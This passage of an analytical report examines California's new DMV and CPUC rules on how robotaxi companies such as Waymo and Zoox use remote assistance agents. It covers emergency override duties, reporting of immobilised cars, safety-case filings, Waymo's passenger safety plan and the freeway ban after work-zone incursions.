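Under a separate requirement on emergency crews, an assistant must be able to immobilise the car, follow first responders' instructions, let an official move the car if it has an override system, or make it move as an official directs. Because the list is joined by "or", it is unclear whether an assistant needs all of these abilities or only one. If assistants must be able to make the car move, the rule could require more than Waymo's agents managed in Redwood City. Otherwise, Waymo can keep handing its cars over to police officers. Zoox has more reason to make sure its staff can move a car, because its robotaxi has no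 driver's seat for an officer to use.

From 1 July 2026, companies applying for permits for light vehicles must also certify that emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, both by phone and through the car. The staff must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not qualify. Waymo's hotline would have missed the 30-second limit during the San Francisco power cut. Companies must explain how they work out the number of agents they need to meet the limit when hundreds of cars are stuck, but the California DMV does not set that number.

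Officials can also declare an area off limits in an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The department warned in its April announcement that it may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate such an order. This is another remote instruction that does not start with a request from a car, and the company would almost certainly have to make it binding on its cars.

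### What the DMV will learn, and what it won't

The DMV now requires some of the information that companies withheld from Markey. A company that applies for a driverless permit, or wants to expand what its permit allows, must submit a description of its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough. The description has to include:

- what prompts a request for remote assistance, and how long responses take
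- what data the agent receives
- the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with it
- how it trains its agents

Waymo's letter to Markey left out the maximum latency.

Companies must also send photographs of the equipment their remote staff use. The DMV's examples of input devices include steering wheels, joysticks and keyboards. A photograph of a steering wheel would be strong evidence of remote driving, but one of a keyboard would prove little, because an agent can use a keyboard either to answer a question or to move a car.

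The public may see much less of these filings than the DMV does. Companies can redact confidential business information, including trade secrets, if they justify each redaction, and only the redacted version may be open to public records requests. Waymo has told the utilities commission that a count of stopped cars was a trade secret, so it may well redact its response times too.

The DMV also requires companies that test driverless cars to file monthly reports on "vehicle immobilizations", starting 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on 28 April, the requirement began on 26 August. Companies must report how long each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether anyone tried remote assistance before a person moved the car. A case like Redwood City would appear as a failed attempt at remote assistance. The form does not require companies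 to explain why the attempt failed, so it would not show whether the ADS had rejected the agents' suggestions.

A stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car is stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the December power cut, only the 64 or so in which people had to move a car would count. A car that an assistant frees with a command does not seem to fit the definition, although the form has an entry for such cases.

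The testing rules do not require companies to count requests for remote assistance, the answers agents give or the answers the ADS rejects. They also end the older disengagement reports, which the department says included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only system failures that made a test driver in the car take over. The new reports are a better measure of serious faults, but they omit cases where a driverless car relies on a remote agent to interpret the road, because no test driver is in the car.

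### Waymo's passenger safety plan

Waymo sent the California Public Utilities Commission an updated passenger safety plan with its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) on 28 January 2026, one week before the Senate hearing. The company was asking to carry paying passengers in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai.

In the letter's list of changes to the plan, "agents" means Rider Support staff, who can now arrange a replacement ride when a trip is interrupted. They provide customer support, not remote assistance, although the DMV groups both under "remote operations support". Waymo's blog posts about remote assistance are about the fleet response staff. A reader who searches these documents for "agents" could easily confuse the two jobs.

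The difference in emphasis reflects what the commission requires. A plan must explain how passengers learn about the service, find the right car, contact the company during a ride and get help if something goes wrong. The commission leaves driving safety to the DMV and does not specifically require plans to cover what a remote agent can make a car do.

The letter describes Californians riding "with no human behind the wheel", almost the same phrase Peña used in the Senate. In an attached statement of where and when its cars may drive, Waymo writes that the ADS can reach a minimal risk condition if it encounters conditions outside those limits. This agrees with the company's public claim that its cars do not depend on agents for safety.

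In the attached statement, Waymo is more open about another kind of remote influence, writing that it "may dynamically adjust operating parameters" for some or all of its cars, including the areas where they drive. Staff can therefore keep cars away from a road or a neighbourhood without waiting for a request. This is closer to dispatching than to remote assistance, but it shows that Waymo's phrase "only when requested" applies to one group of employees and not to everything the company can tell its cars to do.

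Waymo also lists a Resilience and Incident Management team that prepares for events affecting passengers and the fleet. It says it is exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. The list has no mention of the power cut five weeks earlier. Commission staff wanted more detail. In a May supplement, Waymo described its incident response teams, the changes it can make to operations and how it keeps passengers informed, according to the CPUC. It also explained how it detects children riding alone and intervenes.

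The staff's approval on 14 August is weak evidence about what Waymo's remote assistance agents can do. The staff checked whether the plan covered the required topics for the new areas and the new vehicle, but did not check whether Waymo's account of its agents was accurate.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

The DMV has used its power to restrict a permit. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents in construction zones.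 It recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July.

Waymo issued another recall in November, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the remedy is a software update. Neither the DMV's stated grounds for the ban nor Popa's and Hogan's descriptions of the recalls attribute any part of the cause or remedy to remote agents.

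The companies most often use construction zones as their example of a car requesting help, so it matters whether these cars sent requests before entering the closures. Agents who wait for requests had no chance to stop the cars if none was sent, but if the cars did send requests, an agent may have given a wrong answer, as in Austin. On US 101, it seems more likely that the cars sent no request, because three cars making the same mistake suggests a shared software fault, though a single wrong instruction to several cars could have had the same result.

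The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This makes the ADS, rather than remote agents, responsible for handling these situations. That is sensible at freeway speeds, because a car could be well inside a closure before an agent had looked at the cones and replied.
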